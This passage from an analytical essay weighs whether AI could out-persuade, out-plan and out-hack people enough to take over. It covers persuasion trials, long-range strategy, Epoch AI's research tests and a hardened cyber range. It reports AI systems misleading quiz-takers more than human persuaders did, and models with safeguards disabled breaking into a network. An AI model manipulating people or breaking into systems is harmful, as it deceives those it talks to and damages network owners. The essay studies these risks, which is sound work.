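| Lin and colleagues | 2,306 | None | AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points out of 100 toward Harris | None |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | None | The most persuasive version moved opinions about 16 points out of 100 | None |
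| Schoenegger and colleagues | 1,242 | Participants paid to persuade | AI got people to choose a wrong answer 46% of the time, human persuaders 35% | Part of a quiz bonus |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | Experts | 54% clicked on the AI's links and 54% on the experts' | None, though a real attack could be costly |

In the quiz, people who faced no persuader answered about 70% of questions correctly. This fell to 62% when a person misled them and to 55% when the AI did, so the AI's effect was roughly twice as large. The AI was clearly better at talking people out of money, but the sums were small and the human persuaders had no training. A good salesperson or an experienced fraudster might have matched it. In the one trial with expert rivals, the AI tied with them.

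The persuasion prediction is therefore in doubt, but none of the five trials refutes it, because none compares AI with trained human persuaders when the people being persuaded could lose something serious. Researchers can't ethically talk people into serious harm, so better evidence may have to come from studies of real scams. The models in these trials are also long out of date, which makes it more likely that AI is now much more persuasive than people, though the trials can't show this.

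The people who took the quiz lost money because they believed something false, not because someone persuaded them to choose an answer they knew was wrong. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are sceptical of superhuman manipulation. They remark that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little extra intelligence helps. That reason applies better to persuading someone to choose what they know is wrong than to giving them a false belief. But parents do get toys back, usually by changing the child's choices instead of winning the argument. They offer something else or say that it's bedtime.

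How much skill helps a persuader therefore depends on what the other person wants and can check. The owner of the software company has a firm offer of 8 million dollars, so hardly anything the buyer says about its vision should make her accept 6 million. But the buyer might convince her that the other bidder is about to withdraw. Being a better liar helps the buyer little if she can phone the other bidder and ask, but much more if she has no way to check.

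### Long-range strategy

Forecasts and conversations are short tasks, but taking over a market or a country would require years of planning. Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that a machine would have the smallest advantage in such long-term planning. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields. But they claim that better information processing brings diminishing returns over longer horizons, because prediction errors grow until even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

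Barak and Edelman divide work by how soon somebody can judge it. A bridge design, a program or a chess game is a short-term task in their sense, because others can evaluate the result on its own. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term, because nobody can tell whether it was good until the company has carried it out. They imagine two firms, one run by a person with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. In the first, an AI adviser can explain that selling at a loss will increase the firm's market share, and the human chief executive can check whether it does. In the second, the AI chief executive might propose something like a queen sacrifice, justified only by a vast tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in a world as unpredictable as ours.

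In their comparison, people are at much less of a disadvantage than in a match between people and a machine. An AI with long-term goals would have to beat people with powerful AI tools of their own, which they could use to find and close weaknesses in their defences. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's point about people working with AI, but it leads to a clearer prediction, that the firm with the human chief executive will keep up.

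As evidence that strategy depends less on raw intelligence, they cite Swedish men's scores on tests for military service:

| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
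| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman say that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, we would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

The table is weak evidence for their conclusion. Doctors aren't near three standard deviations either, but that doesn't mean medicine has little use for information processing. Medical schools select students partly by exam results, whereas leaders also need ambition, contacts and other qualities that the army didn't test. Chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, as we would expect if intelligence helped with larger and more complicated decisions. And differences among Swedish men are little guide to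 a mind far outside the human range.

Barak and Edelman also explain why long-range strategy may be hard for machines to learn. Suppose that each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, and that the learner gets feedback only on completing the plan. About 60% of ten-step attempts reach the end, but only 0.6% of hundred-step attempts do. AlphaZero could reset the board and try again, which a company can't do. This is a real obstacle, but people face it too, and an AI can learn from the records of many companies instead of running them all itself.

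One reader objected that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. This is the rich-domain argument again, with the same gap, because nobody has shown that such a strategy exists. Another reader objected to the classification of jobs. Mathematicians sometimes follow a plan for decades, as when Grigori Perelman completed Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, while many chief executives care mainly about the next quarter. AI has since become very good at solving hard mathematical problems, so it can handle a long project if it can check the steps along the way.

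Another reply, based on the pinball example, is that a company's managers can succeed without a ten-year forecast because they watch the results of a strategy and correct course. A manager who notices problems sooner and corrects them better will gain a little each time. But each correction is a short-term decision, which Barak and Edelman think people with AI advisers could make just as well. Their argument then depends on whether people can understand the advice and act on it quickly enough. People can't add anything in chess, but they might in a company that makes a few large decisions a year.

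There is little direct evidence of how well AI can manage a business. In spring 2025 Anthropic let one of its models run a small shop in its office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into giving them discounts. Newer models did better later that year, but running a snack shop for a few months doesn't test long-range strategy. Luck also affects how any one company does, so it would be hard to learn much from a single experiment. To show that AI chief executives were slightly better than human ones, somebody would have to put them in charge of many firms.

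### AI on a research group's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models can do the group's own work. Epoch AI (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that staff graded six recent models by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard tests. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

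On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Epoch's employees meet the standard with the same facts, so chance or missing information can't explain these failures. The models failed because of poor judgment, which seems to be a form of limited search that faster calculation alone doesn't fix.

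Epoch's results are evidence against the idea that a machine that excels at games and mathematics will excel at everything else at once. They don't show that people are near the limit at research, because a test that uses human work as its standard can't measure how much better than that anyone could do. Forecasting bots were also far behind professionals in mid-2025 and had nearly caught up by the following spring. But Metaculus can score a forecast automatically once the event has happened, while somebody at Epoch has to read a report to judge whether it picked out the right findings. Developers may find it harder to train models for work that a person has to judge.

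### Routes into a hardened network

Computer security provides the clearest recent evidence that real systems contain winning moves nobody has listed. The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest network without help in every run they completed. The designers had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. The models did original security research to get through, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

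Arbital's tic-tac-toe player with a radio made of transistors was a thought experiment, but here the institute built an actual system that was meant to be hard to enter, and the models found routes in that it had not put there. Anyone who concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures that there was no way in would have been wrong within months. GPT-5.6 Sol failed because its search was limited. The flaws were already in the system, and a player with better methods could find them without luck or secret knowledge.

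The models had some help that a real attacker might lack. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. The test shows that unknown routes exist, but it doesn't show that only a machine could find them, because it doesn't compare the models with the best human hackers.

Security differs from politics and the weather because defenders can reduce the number of flaws there are to find. They can usually repair a flaw once they know about it, and the owner of a network can pay for the same search as an attacker. Barak and Edelman hope that AI tools will let people prove mathematically that important programs have no flaws of certain kinds. Such a proof would guarantee that even a superintelligence couldn't exploit flaws of those kinds, as long as the program runs on a machine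 that behaves as the proof assumes, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from persuading an employee to hand over the password.
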